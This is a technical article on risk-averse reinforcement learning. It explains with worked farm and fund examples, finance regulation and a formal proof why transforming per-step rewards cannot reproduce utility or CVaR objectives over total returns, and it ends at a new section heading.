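# Why transforming per-step rewards cannot reproduce a risk-averse objective over total returns

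## What is the difference between risk at each step and risk in the total?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward, a number it receives at each step. The usual measure of success is the average total reward. This average doesn't show how widely the totals vary, and in medicine, finance or farming, one ruinous total can matter more than a slightly better average. Risk-averse reinforcement learning trains agents to avoid such totals. A popular shortcut is to keep the learning method unchanged and make bad rewards count for more. In general, this does not optimize the intended objective, because a run can include bad steps and still have a good total.

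### The standard problem

Researchers describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the starting state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every current state and action. It also has a reward function and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

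*Safe RL*, a set of lecture slides (Petrik, 2023), illustrates this with a farm. The state is the pest population and the weather, the action is a choice of pesticide and dose, and the reward is the crop yield minus the cost of the pesticide. One episode, or complete run, lasts a year. There is no reliable simulator to practise on, and a failed crop can be catastrophic.

The return is the total of the rewards over an episode:

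$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 1 this is a plain sum, which is all the small examples below need. The return is random even when the farmer's behaviour is fixed, because the weather is. (Ignorance is another source of risk, for instance about how the pests respond to the spray. Petrik treats it separately, and it plays no part in what follows.)

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Delage (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*, distinguishes three kinds by the information they can use. A stationary policy uses only the current state, so a farmer following one sprays the same dose whenever the same pests appear in the same weather. A Markovian policy can also use the date. A history-dependent policy can use everything that has happened so far, including how much money the farmer has already made or lost that season.

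The standard aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return, a mean-optimal policy. What makes this aim tractable is that an average can be taken in stages. Suppose the agent knows, for every state it could reach tomorrow, the best expected total from there onwards. Then the best it can do from state s today is

$$v_t(s) = \max_a \Big( r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v_{t+1}(s') \Big),$$

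where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′. One starts at the last step and works backwards, and most learning algorithms in the field approximate some version of this calculation. Nothing in the formula records what the agent has already earned. Past earnings add the same amount to every option still open, so they cannot change which option has the highest average. That is why some stationary policy always achieves the highest expected return, a fact on which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, lean heavily. (If an episode has a fixed length, the state has to include the time left.)

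### Two ways to be averse to bad totals

Petrik shows three policies for the farm, each with an expected profit of $1,000 a season. Their profits are distributed quite differently, but the standard aim of maximizing expected profit ranks them equally.

Economists usually express a dislike of such spread with a concave utility function, in which each further unit of return adds less utility than the one before. The agent then maximises the expected value of U(G), where U is the utility function and G is the whole return. Skalse and Abate give the example of a policy that reliably achieves 5, against one that achieves 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The gamble has the higher mean, 5.5. But if utility is the square root of the return, the certain 5 has a utility of about 2.24, while the gamble has an expected utility of half of √11, about 1.66, which is the same as the utility of a certain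 return of 2.75.

How cautious the agent is depends on the curve of its utility function. In the exponential utility, U(x) = 1 − e^(−αx), the parameter α sets the degree of caution. At α = 0.1 the agent prefers the sure 5, but at α = 0.01 the curve is so nearly straight over this range that the agent prefers the gamble. Existing wealth can also matter. If 100 is added to every outcome in the example, the square root slightly favours the gamble (10.27 against 10.25). An agent with this utility may therefore need to know what it has earned so far to choose well, and the standard recursion leaves that information out.

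Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, takes another route. It is the average of the worst α share of returns, where α is a level that the designer picks, such as 5% or 20%. (This α has nothing to do with the one in the exponential utility.) Suppose that a farmer who sprays lightly faces ten equally likely seasons, with these returns in thousands of dollars:

−30, −10, 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 15

Heavy spraying costs more in good years and protects the crop in bad ones:

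−4, −3, −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6

Both lists average 1. At α = 20%, CVaR averages the worst two of the ten seasons, giving (−30 − 10)/2 = −20 for light spraying and −3.5 for heavy spraying.

| Level α | CVaR, light spraying | CVaR, heavy spraying |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −30 | −4 |
| 15% | −23.3 | −3.7 |
| 20% | −20 | −3.5 |
| 50% | −6.8 | −1.4 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

At 100% the worst share is the whole list, and CVaR is simply the mean.

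The 15% row needs some care. The worst 15% of the light-spraying seasons consists of the whole of the −30 season, which has a probability of 10%, and half of the −10 season. The average is (0.10 × −30 + 0.05 × −10)/0.15, or −23.3. A common shortcut averages every return at or below the 15% quantile, and it would give −20. Petrik warns that this shortcut is wrong when returns come in discrete lumps. The exact definition averages the quantiles themselves:

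$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \int_0^\alpha q_p(G)\, dp,$$

where q_p(G) is the return at the p-quantile. (An equivalent formula measures shortfalls below a threshold, and it becomes useful once the agent can keep track of its earnings.)

CVaR in this form is an average of returns, so higher is better, and every CVaR below follows that convention. Much of the literature, including Delage, uses costs instead, so lower is better and the bad tail is the upper one. In one of Delage's examples, the mean cost is 2.72 and the CVaR "at 95%" is 9, which means the worst 5% of outcomes have an average cost of 9. In terms of returns, that is a CVaR of −9 at α = 5%.

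Value-at-risk is the return at which the tail begins, so it does not reflect the size of the losses beyond that point. Averaging the tail takes those losses into account. Petrik plots two distributions that have the same value-at-risk, −8.2 at the 20% level, but different losses beyond it. The single worst case is easy to state, but Petrik considers it overly conservative.

CVaR and a concave utility often favour the same policy. In the example from Skalse and Abate, the sure 5 also has the higher CVaR at every α below 11/12. But while a utility function gives a season that ends at −10 the same value under every policy, that season's effect on CVaR depends on how it ranks among the policy's other seasons. At α = 20%, the −10 season makes up half of the worst share under light spraying, but it would drop out of the calculation under a policy with two seasons worse than −10. This dependence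 on rank makes CVaR harder to reproduce with rewards than a utility function.

### Making bad rewards count for more

CVaR of the total does not fit the standard recursion. A nested risk measure takes the worst 20% at every stage, which is generally not the same as taking the worst 20% of yearly totals. Value-at-risk is no easier to optimize. Petrik notes that its optimal policy depends on history and is NP-hard to find, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

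So it is tempting to leave the method as it is and change the numbers that go into it. The designer picks a fixed function u, replaces each reward r by u(r), and has the agent maximise the expected sum as before. A simple choice is to leave gains alone and double losses, so that −4 becomes −8. Every existing algorithm still runs. The trouble is where the function sits. Aversion to bad totals calls for

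$$U(r_0 + r_1 + r_2 + \dots), \quad \text{whereas the transform gives} \quad u(r_0) + u(r_1) + u(r_2) + \dots$$

Risk at each step and risk in the total can differ even when nothing is left to chance. Suppose the farmer can either spend 4 on pesticide in spring and be certain of taking in 6 at harvest, for a total of 2, or skip the pesticide and be certain of 1. The first plan is better under CVaR at every level and under every utility that increases with the total, because both totals are certain and 2 is more than 1. If the loss at each step is doubled, the first plan scores −8 + 6 = −2 and the second still scores 1, so the agent rejects a safe investment because of its loss in spring.

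Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, call a non-linear transform of each reward the simplest approach, but regard it as closer to a subjective weighting of outcomes than to a measure of risk. That seems right, because a designer who doubles losses has specified how much a loss at one step should count, but not how outcomes at different steps combine in the total.

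Amplifying bad rewards can still be useful for other purposes. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, did this when training a chatbot. Developers often train chatbots on the combined scores of several reward models, which are programs that rate a response for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If the scores are simply added, a dangerous answer can make up for its low harmlessness score by being very helpful. Maura-Rivero and colleagues therefore multiplied any harmlessness score below a threshold by a penalty factor, and flattened the scores above it with a logarithm. The best settings they found were a threshold of 0 and a factor of 2.

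They trained a small model, Gemma 2B, with and without the transform, and had a larger language model compare the answers. Excluding ties, the version with the transform won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% of those on helpfulness. When they set the penalty factor back to 1 and kept the logarithm, harmlessness fell slightly and helpfulness fell a lot, because the model started dodging questions.

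This is decent evidence, from one small model and an automated judge, that the shape of a reward function matters. It doesn't tell us about risk over many steps, because each response receives a single harmlessness score, and for that score transforming the reward is the same as transforming the total. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also had a good reason to stop the helpfulness and harmlessness scores from offsetting each other, because a dangerous answer stays dangerous however helpful it is. With money over a season, however, a spring expense does no harm if the harvest repays it, so an objective over the total has to let the two cancel.

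### What may the new reward depend on?

Ido Greenberg, a researcher in risk-averse reinforcement learning, argues more broadly in the post "Reward Is Not Enough for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning" that expressing risk aversion through the rewards is often unnatural, impractical or impossible. Only the claim of impossibility is mathematical, and whether it holds depends on how much freedom the designer has in choosing the new reward.

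With a per-step transform the designer has very little. One function u applies everywhere, so an expense of 4 becomes −8 whatever the circumstances.

A designer may instead write a new reward function on states and actions from scratch. This function can penalise an expense of 4 when there are few pests but not when there are many. It is still a Markov reward, meaning that it depends only on the current transition.

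The most flexible option is a reward that can depend on the episode's whole history. It can penalise an expense when the farm is already in debt but not otherwise, even if the expense, pests and weather are the same.

Each of these options includes the one before it, provided that the original reward depends only on the state and action. So if no history-based reward can reproduce a given objective, none of the narrower kinds can either, but a wider kind may be able to reproduce an objective that per-step transforms cannot.

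A reward can reproduce a risk-averse objective in two senses. In the weaker sense, the policy that maximizes expected return under the new reward is also optimal for the risk-averse objective. In the stricter sense, expected return under the new reward ranks every pair of policies as the risk-averse objective does. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter test because training in complex environments seldom reaches the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

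## Why does a transform of daily rewards miss the risk in an annual return?

A per-step transform scores a policy by the expected sum of u(r_t), the transformed rewards. The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, even when the terms influence one another. Over a year of 250 trading days, therefore,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{250} u(r_t)\Big] = \sum_{t=1}^{250} \mathbb{E}[u(r_t)].$$

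Each term on the right-hand side depends only on the distribution of a single day's reward. The risk in the annual total also depends on how the daily rewards depend on one another. A bad day may tend to be followed by a good one that offsets it, or by more bad days. The right-hand side is the same in both cases, whatever function the designer picks. Using a different function for each date doesn't help, because each term would still involve only one day.

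### Three funds with the same daily odds

Suppose an agent must choose one of three funds and keep its money there for the whole year. On any given day, each fund gains 1 or loses 1 with equal chance. In the paired fund, a new coin toss decides the result on each odd-numbered day, and the next day reverses it. In the independent fund, a new toss decides each day's result. In the one-toss fund, a single toss on the first day decides the result for every day of the year.

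The paired fund always ends the year at 0, and the one-toss fund ends at either +250 or −250. The independent fund's total has a standard deviation of √250, or about 15.8. Because it is the sum of many independent tosses, the total is approximately normally distributed. The worst 5% of a normal distribution averages 2.06 standard deviations below the mean, so the fund's CVaR at 5% is about −32.6.

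| Fund | Score with losses doubled | Standard deviation of the year | CVaR of the year at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | −125 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | −125 | 15.8 | −32.6 |
| One-toss | −125 | 250 | −250 |

All three funds get the same score because each has on average 125 days worth +1 and 125 days worth −2. Any other transform u also gives all three the same score, 125 × (u(1) + u(−1)).

The missing information is easiest to find in the formula for the variance of the total, the square of its standard deviation:

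$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \sum_t \mathrm{Var}(r_t) + 2\sum_{s<t} \mathrm{Cov}(r_s, r_t).$$

The covariance of two days is positive if they tend to be good or bad together, and negative if they tend to offset each other. The daily variances add up to 250 in every fund, and the variance of the annual return also includes each pair's covariance, counted twice. In the paired fund, 125 pairs of days have a covariance of −1, which reduces the variance of the annual return to zero. In the one-toss fund, all 31,125 pairs have a covariance of +1, which raises it to 62,500, the square of 250. The expected sum of transformed rewards has no covariance terms.

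When the funds are tied, the agent could still happen to pick a safe one, but a slightly higher payoff would make it choose the risky one. If the one-toss fund paid 1.01 instead of 1 on its good days, every transform that gives more credit for a larger gain would rank it first. Punishing losses more heavily wouldn't change this, because losses are equally common and equally large in all three funds. The agent would accept an even chance of losing 250 in return for an extra 1.25 on average over the year.

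A reward that depends on states and actions could avoid the problem in this example by penalizing the choice of the one-toss fund. The designer would then have to know in advance which fund is risky and how risky it is, which is presumably what the agent was meant to work out.

### Penalising swings in a certain total

Some real assets behave much like the paired fund. The lecture notes *Time Diversification* describe a ten-year bond that cannot default. A buyer who holds it to maturity knows the ten-year return from the start, even though the price moves in the meantime. If the return over the early years is unexpectedly high, the return over the remaining years must be lower by the same amount (measured in logarithms, so that returns add up), so the two have a correlation of −1. For an agent whose losses count double, each fall in the price subtracts twice as much as the later recovery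 adds back.

This can make the agent choose a certain loss. An account that loses 0.2 every day ends the year at −50. With losses doubled, its score is −100, which is higher than the paired fund's −125, so the agent prefers the account even though the paired fund always ends the year at 0.

As with the farmer's spring expense, transforming each reward separately can misrank plans even when nothing is random. Suppose plan X pays +10 and then −8, and plan Y pays +0.5 twice. X has the higher total, 2 against 1, but doubling each loss gives X a score of −6 and Y a score of +1.

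A milder penalty can also put X behind Y. If losses count k times, X scores 10 − 8k, which is below Y's score of 1 when k exceeds 1.125. A smooth curve has the same effect. Applying the exponential utility 1 − e^(−0.1x) to each payment gives X about −0.59 and Y about 0.10. Applying it once to the totals gives X 0.18 and Y 0.10, so X is ahead again.

A concave per-step transform therefore partly expresses a preference for even payments over time. An investor who can't borrow to cover the −8 may have good reason to prefer even payments, but that is different from being averse to risk in the total return.

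### Scaling daily risk up to a year

Finance has long had a version of this problem, because analysts often measure risk over days or months and quote it for a year. A common measure is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. The usual shortcut for annualizing it is to multiply a monthly ratio by √12, or a daily one by the square root of the number of trading days in a year.

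The shortcut assumes that the periods are uncorrelated and equally variable. Over n periods, the average total is n times the average for one period. Under that assumption, the variance is also n times as large, so the standard deviation grows by a factor of √n, and so does the ratio of the average to the standard deviation.

Adding 0.05 to every day's result and setting the risk-free rate to zero gives each of the three funds a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.05. The shortcut then gives each an annual ratio of 0.79. This is correct for the independent fund, whose annual total has a mean of 12.5 and a standard deviation of 15.8. The one-toss fund's true annual ratio is 12.5/250, or 0.05, the same as its daily ratio. The paired fund's annual total doesn't vary, so its standard deviation is zero and its annual ratio is infinite.

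Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, concluded that multiplying monthly Sharpe ratios by √12 to annualize them is valid only under very special circumstances. He derived the correct conversion for stationary returns, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. In his example of mutual funds and hedge funds, correlation between months made the shortcut overstate a hedge fund's annual ratio by as much as 65%. At 65%, the true annual standard deviation is 1.65 times the one the shortcut implies, and the true variance is about 2.7 times as large. Lo also found that correcting for the correlation could change the ranking of hedge funds dramatically.

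One source of such correlation is illiquidity, which Getmansky, Lo and Makarov studied in a sample of 908 hedge funds. If a fund's assets seldom trade, its reported returns may reflect a fall in value gradually over several months. Each monthly loss then looks small, so the reported volatility is too low and the Sharpe ratio too high. A trading agent with a per-step transform could underestimate risk in the same way. If the transform penalises large losses more than proportionally, say by squaring them, a single loss of 10 receives a penalty of 100, while ten losses of 1 receive a total penalty of only 10. The agent would favour assets that lose money slowly over assets that lose the same amount at once.

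Lin and Chou criticise an earlier study by Hodges, Taylor and Yoder, which simulated long holding periods by drawing past returns at random, one at a time. They point out that this breaks any link between successive returns, and so overestimates the Sharpe ratio when returns are positively correlated over time. The same operation is a useful check on a reward function. Shuffling days between simulated years does not change the average score under a per-step transform, but it can greatly change the CVaR of the annual total.

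Banking regulation allows some scaling of risk figures but not all. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank capital, measures market risk by expected shortfall, which is another name for CVaR, expressed in losses. Banks must use the 97.5% level, or the worst 2.5% of outcomes. They must calculate the basic ten-day figure from ten-day changes in prices and other risk factors, "without scaling from a shorter horizon", so they may not multiply a one-day figure by √10.

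For longer horizons, however, the rules require banks to scale up the ten-day figure in proportion to the square root of time. Each type of risk has a liquidity horizon, roughly the time a bank would need to sell or hedge the position in a stressed market. This horizon is 10 days for the share prices of large companies, 60 for the credit spreads of high-yield corporate bonds and 120 for the volatility of credit spreads. If all of a portfolio's risks had a 120-day horizon, the requirement would be based on √12, or about 3.5, times the ten-day figure.

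The ban on scaling one-day figures up to ten days prevents errors for all three original funds, which lack the added 0.05. At the 2.5% level, each fund has a one-day CVaR of −1, and multiplying by √10 would give −3.2. The true ten-day CVaR from the start of the year is 0 for the paired fund, −6.9 for the independent fund and −10 for the one-toss fund.

The independent fund's standard deviation scales with the square root of time, but the tail of its losses grows faster, because the fund can lose at most 1 in a day and up to 10 in ten days. Independence alone therefore doesn't make CVaR scale with the square root of time. CVaR does scale this way if the daily changes are also normally distributed with a mean of zero.

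Using real ten-day changes captures the dependence between days within each window, but scaling beyond ten days still leaves out dependence between windows. The result can be too cautious. Bayarmaa and Dong, in *The consequences of the Basel III requirements for the liquidity horizon*, found that the regulatory figure systematically overstated the true expected shortfall on data from two US share indexes. Dependence between days may not be the reason, but the finding is a reason not to assume that scaled figures always err in the same direction.

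### What trading agents with risk penalties optimise

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) notes that measures such as the Sharpe ratio describe a whole series of returns and do not split into daily parts. Designers of trading agents therefore tend to use substitutes in the reward, often several at once. Many of these composite rewards go beyond a per-step transform, because they can depend on the state of the market or the agent's past results. Whether they capture the risk in the total return depends on what their terms add up to.

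In *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning*, Gelissen and Yuan (2026) train an agent to divide money each month between three US share indexes, three Chinese share funds and a gold fund. The agent's reward for a month is the change in the utility of its wealth, minus 0.05 times the CVaR of the coming month's loss. They estimate this CVaR by simulating 512 possible months from a statistical model of the market and averaging the 26 largest losses.

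Over an episode, the changes in utility cancel except for the first and last values, because the utility at the end of one month is also the utility at the start of the next. The agent's objective is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[U(W_T/W_0) - 0.05\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} C_t\Big],$$

where W_0 and W_T are the initial and final wealth, C_t is the CVaR of the next month's loss given what the agent knows at time t, and U(x) = 1 − 1/x. (The training procedure also includes two small terms that steer the portfolio weights.) The utility part does express aversion to risk in the total. The CVaR part is a sum of monthly charges, and Gelissen and Yuan state explicitly that it differs from the CVaR of the total loss.

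The difference can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose the three funds carried the same kind of charge every day. The independent fund would pay 1 each day, or 250 over the year, because it could lose 1 on any day. The paired fund would pay 1 on each odd-numbered day. On even-numbered days the result is already known, so the charge is the coming loss, or a credit for the coming gain. These average out to zero, so its expected charge for the year is 125. In the one-toss fund only the first day is uncertain, and the later charges average out to zero, so its expected charge for the year is 1.

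The one-toss fund would thus receive the smallest risk penalty, despite having by far the worst annual CVaR. That would make some sense if the agent could sell after a bad first day and avoid the losses it foresees, but in the example the money is locked in. Only the utility of final wealth could protect the agent from the one-toss fund.

In a test on 22 months of market data, Gelissen and Yuan's agent grew its portfolio at an annual rate of 34.13% and had a higher Sharpe ratio than six comparison strategies. That is a good result for the method as a whole, but 22 months is far too short to show what its worst 5% of years would look like.

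Other trading agents receive penalties based on drawdown, the percentage by which a portfolio has fallen from its highest value so far. In *PPO-HRAP*, Duong and Huynh (2026) trained an agent to trade a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Its daily reward is the logarithm of the portfolio's growth, minus penalties for any increase in drawdown, for deviating from a rule-based target position and for trading. The drawdown penalty is higher when the market is volatile. The agent maximises the expected discounted sum of these rewards.

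Drawdown depends on the past, so this reward contains information that a per-step transform leaves out. But the sum of daily increases in drawdown differs from the largest drawdown. Ignoring discounting and changes in volatility, a portfolio that falls 5% below its peak ten times, recovering each time, is penalized for 50 percentage points, while one that falls 40% once is penalized for only 40.

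In Duong and Huynh's main test, covering 2020 to 2022, the agent's largest drawdown was 18.47%, against 34.10% for buying and holding the fund. How much the reward contributed to this difference is hard to tell, because the fixed rule supplied 60% of the weight in each position and the learned policy supplied the rest. When they repeated the training with five random seeds, an agent trained with a different learning algorithm and rewarded only for profit had a better average Sharpe ratio and a smaller average drawdown than their agent, but a lower return.

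*Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) describes a reward that penalizes the squared drawdown at every step, so the total penalty depends on how long a portfolio stays below its peak as well as how far it falls. A portfolio that stays 10% below its peak for 250 days accumulates about three times the penalty of one that stays 40% below for five days.

Applying a penalty once, at the end of the year, does not necessarily solve the problem either. The reward in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (Srivastava, Aryan and Singh, 2025) combines annualised return, two measures of performance relative to the market, and a penalty for downside deviation. Downside deviation is the square root of the average squared daily loss, counting days with gains as zero. The paper does not specify whether the agent receives this reward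 daily or once per episode. If the agent received it once a year, the average penalty would be about 0.71 for both the paired fund and the independent fund. For the one-toss fund, the penalty would be 0 in a good year and 1 in a bad one, an average of 0.5. The riskiest fund would again have the smallest average penalty, because the formula still measures the size of daily losses and does not account for whether gains on other days offset them.

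*From Risk-Neutral to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Lestia, Effendie and colleagues, 2026) applies CVaR to an episode's total reward, but it first transforms the reward at each step by multiplying the change in portfolio value by a constant and clipping the result to between −1 and 1. A one-day crash of 5 after scaling is clipped to a loss of 1, while three successive daily losses of 1 still add up to 3, so the agent could treat the crash as milder even though it loses more money. If the constant is small enough that no daily change reaches the limits, the clipping has no effect and the agent optimises the CVaR of its total gain.

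## Which utilities of the total can be written as a sum of step rewards?

The farm and the three funds show particular transforms going wrong. A short proof covers all transforms at once. Take an episode of two steps with rewards x and y, and suppose a designer has found functions f and g such that

$$U(x+y) = f(x) + g(y)$$

for every x and y in some interval around zero. The two functions may differ, so the designer is free to treat the second step differently from the first. If U is continuous, it must then be a straight line.

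To see this, set y = 0, which gives f(x) = U(x) − g(0). Setting x = 0 gives g(y) = U(y) − f(0), and setting both to zero gives f(0) + g(0) = U(0). Putting these together,

$$U(x+y) - U(x) = U(y) - U(0).$$

The left-hand side is the value of an extra y to an agent that already has x, and the right-hand side is its value to an agent that has nothing. If we define V(x) = U(x) − U(0), the equation becomes V(x + y) = V(x) + V(y). Doubling an amount therefore doubles its value, and halving it halves its value. The same holds for every rational multiple and, by continuity, for every real multiple. So V(x) = cx for some constant c, and U(x) = cx + U(0).

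A strictly concave utility violates the equation because an extra y is worth less to an agent that already has something. Four outcomes are enough to show this, without assuming continuity. Let U be the square root and let each reward be 0 or 1. The designer needs f(0) + g(0) = 0, f(1) + g(0) = 1 and f(0) + g(1) = 1. Together these give f(1) + g(1) = 2, but U(2) is about 1.41.

The proof assumes that the total is a sum, that any first reward can occur with any second one, and that the reward for the second step does not depend on the first. The exceptions arise when one of these assumptions fails.

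### Discounted returns

Skalse and Abate prove a related result for endless episodes with discounting. They compare two reward functions on states and actions, R₁ and R₂, with discounted returns G₁ and G₂. A trajectory ξ is an infinite sequence of states and actions. Suppose that γ is at least 0.5 and that G₁ and G₂ rank every pair of trajectories the same way, ties included. The theorem then gives

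$$G_1(\xi) = b\,G_2(\xi) + a$$

for every trajectory, where a and b are fixed numbers and b is positive. If two Markov rewards put all trajectories in the same order, in other words, their returns differ only in unit and starting point.

Their proof is geometric, but a small example shows the main idea. Suppose one state has three actions, with rewards 0, 1 and 4, and γ = 0.5. An agent that always takes the action with reward 1 has a return of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. An agent that takes the action with reward 4 at the second step, and the action with reward 0 at every other step, also has a return of 0.5 × 4 = 2. The new rewards must preserve this tie. Taking square roots would change the rewards to 0, 1 and 2, so the first agent would still have a return of 2, but the second would have a return of only 1. If the rewards of 0 and 4 stay the same, the middle reward must be 1 to keep the tie.

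An agent can always construct such a tie when γ is at least 0.5. By choosing the steps at which it takes the better of two actions, it can reach any return between the two extremes, just as binary digits can express any number between 0 and 1. Each tie forces the new reward of a middle action to have the same relative position between the outer two as its original reward had.

Skalse and Abate then apply the theorem to the standard risk-averse utilities. They take any reward function that is not trivial (one is trivial if every policy has the same expected return), and again assume γ ≥ 0.5. No Markov reward then has a return equal to any of the following on all trajectories:

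- −e^(kG), for any k other than 0 (exponential utility)
- G^(1−k), for any positive k other than 1 (power utility)
- ln G (logarithmic utility)
- G − kG², for positive k, where G never exceeds 1/(2k), the point at which the curve starts to fall (quadratic utility)

The theorem implies that a designer can make an agent cautious only with a Markov reward that misranks some guaranteed totals, as doubling the losses did with the farmer's spring expense. Even a very cautious objective has to rank a guaranteed 2 above a guaranteed 1. But a Markov reward that ranks all guaranteed totals correctly is the original reward in other units, and an agent that maximises its expected return is indifferent to risk.

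Skalse and Abate leave open whether the condition on γ is necessary, and note that practitioners typically use 0.9 or more. Some lower limit on γ is necessary. With γ = 0.1, the payments 0, 1 and 4 put all trajectories in the same order as their square roots 0, 1 and 2, even though no change of units turns one set into the other. The order is the same because the first step at which two trajectories differ outweighs all later steps.

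### When the state reveals the past

The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including many that cannot occur in a given environment. Skalse and Abate note that there are exceptions if only possible trajectories count, such as in a tree-shaped environment, where branches never rejoin, whose final states give no reward. In that environment, the new return can be any transformation of the old one.

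This works because each state in a tree has only one path leading to it, so the state reveals what the agent has earned. Suppose a farmer earns either 4 or 0 in spring and then 5 at harvest, and utility is the square root of the total. After a spring income of 4, the harvest raises the total from 4 to 9 and the utility from 2 to 3, so the designer sets its reward to 1. After a spring income of 0, the harvest raises the utility from 0 to 2.24, so the designer sets its reward to 2.24. In a tree these are two different harvest states, and the rewards add up to the right utility on both branches. If both springs lead to the same harvest state, a Markov reward has to pay the same amount in both cases, and no single amount gives both increases. (With discounting, the designer also divides each increase by the discount that applies at that step.)

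Skalse and Abate do not think this helps much in practice. To write such a reward, the designer needs detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary, and the reward would not have the same effect in another environment. Trees also grow quickly. A fund with two possible results a day has 2^250 possible histories, or about 10^75, in a year of 250 trading days. Adding a running total of earnings to the state supplies the information the utility needs with far fewer states.

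The argument applies whenever the state determines the earnings so far, even if the states don't form a tree. The simplest case is an episode with a single reward, because the earnings before it are always zero. A per-step transform was therefore enough for Maura-Rivero and colleagues' chatbot, which received a single harmlessness score for each answer. It is not enough when a conversation contains several scored answers and the designer cares about the sum of their scores. For example, if two answers score 4 and 5, a per-step square root gives √4 + √5 ≈ 4.24, while the square root of the total is √9 = 3.

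Games that end in a win or a loss are even simpler. They have only two possible totals, and a straight line passes through any two points, so any utility is linear on those totals. Every increasing utility therefore ranks policies by their chance of winning, and the designer cannot express a risk attitude by choosing a different one.

### Wealth that compounds

Investment gains multiply. If an investor starts with wealth W₀ and reinvests everything, and the growth rate in period t is g_t, then final wealth is W₀(1 + g₁)(1 + g₂)… and so on. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

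$$\ln W_T = \ln W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln(1+g_t).$$

Replacing each growth rate g with ln(1 + g) and adding the results gives the logarithmic utility of final wealth relative to starting wealth. For example, a gain of 50% followed by a loss of 50% turns 100 into 75, and ln 1.5 + ln 0.5 = ln 0.75. This doesn't contradict the proof, which applies to totals that are sums, because final wealth is a product of growth factors.

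The logarithmic reward does make an agent more cautious. Suppose a fund gains 50% or loses 40% in each period with equal chance. Its average growth is 5% per period, so an agent that maximises expected wealth puts everything into it. But one gain and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so after five of each, an investor who stays in the fund has 59% of the original sum. The average of ln 1.5 and ln 0.6 is about −0.05, so an agent with the logarithmic reward chooses cash if it must put all its money in either the fund or cash.

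The logarithmic reward is still a sum over periods, so it ignores dependence between them, as any other per-step transform does. That is correct here, because the expected logarithm of final wealth doesn't depend on it either. Suppose the paired fund and the one-toss fund each multiply wealth by 1.01 on a good day and divide it by 1.01 on a bad day. At the end of the year, the paired fund returns the investor's money unchanged, while the one-toss fund either multiplies it by 12 or leaves about 8% of it. The expected logarithm of growth is zero for both, so an investor with logarithmic utility is indifferent between them, though most people who ask for a risk-averse agent presumably would not be.

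The identity fails if the investor adds or withdraws fixed sums along the way, because wealth is then no longer a pure product. It also fails with discounting, which counts early growth more heavily than late growth even though both affect final wealth equally. The daily reward of Duong and Huynh's trading agent included the logarithm of the portfolio's growth, but the agent maximised a discounted sum, so even that part of the total only approximated the logarithm of final wealth.

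### Exponential utility

Exponential utility cannot be a sum of step rewards, but it has the next best property. Write β for the degree of caution, to keep it apart from the level of CVaR. Then

$$e^{-\beta(x+y)} = e^{-\beta x} \cdot e^{-\beta y},$$

so what the agent has already earned multiplies the outcome of every remaining option by the same positive factor. It cannot change which option is best. An agent with exponential utility therefore takes the same gambles whether it is rich or poor, and does not need to know its earnings so far.

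This makes a backward calculation possible. The agent works with certainty equivalents, where the certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent likes exactly as much:

$$\mathrm{CE}(G) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta G}\big].$$

For small β this is roughly the mean minus β/2 times the variance, and as β approaches zero it becomes the mean. With a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the best certainty equivalent that the agent can achieve from state s onwards is

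$$v_t(s) = \max_a \Big( r(s,a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{-\beta v_{t+1}(s')} \Big).$$

The designer keeps the original rewards and changes the standard recursion only by replacing the average of tomorrow's value with its certainty equivalent. Howard and Matheson published this approach in 1972, and Borkar later adapted Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, to it.

If the rewards at different steps are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so the certainty equivalents of the steps add up to that of the total. The three funds from the year of coin tosses show what happens when the rewards are not independent. With β = 0.1, a daily toss for +1 or −1 has a certainty equivalent of about −0.05.

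| Fund | Sum of the daily certainty equivalents | Certainty equivalent of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Paired | −12.5 | 0 |
| Independent | −12.5 | −12.5 |
| One-toss | −12.5 | −243.1 |

The recursion gives the values in the right-hand column as long as the state includes whatever predicts the next day, such as the last result. Adding up the daily figures is correct only for the independent fund.

Applying the exponential to each reward leads to the best policy for the total when an agent chooses a new bet every day, the bets are independent, and no choice affects later ones. This works because the bet with the highest expected exponential utility on a given day also has the highest certainty equivalent. The transform still doesn't rank all policies correctly, since it places a plan that pays 10 and then −8 below one that pays 0.5 twice, even though the first plan has the higher total.

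### Which objectives can an agent optimise without memory?

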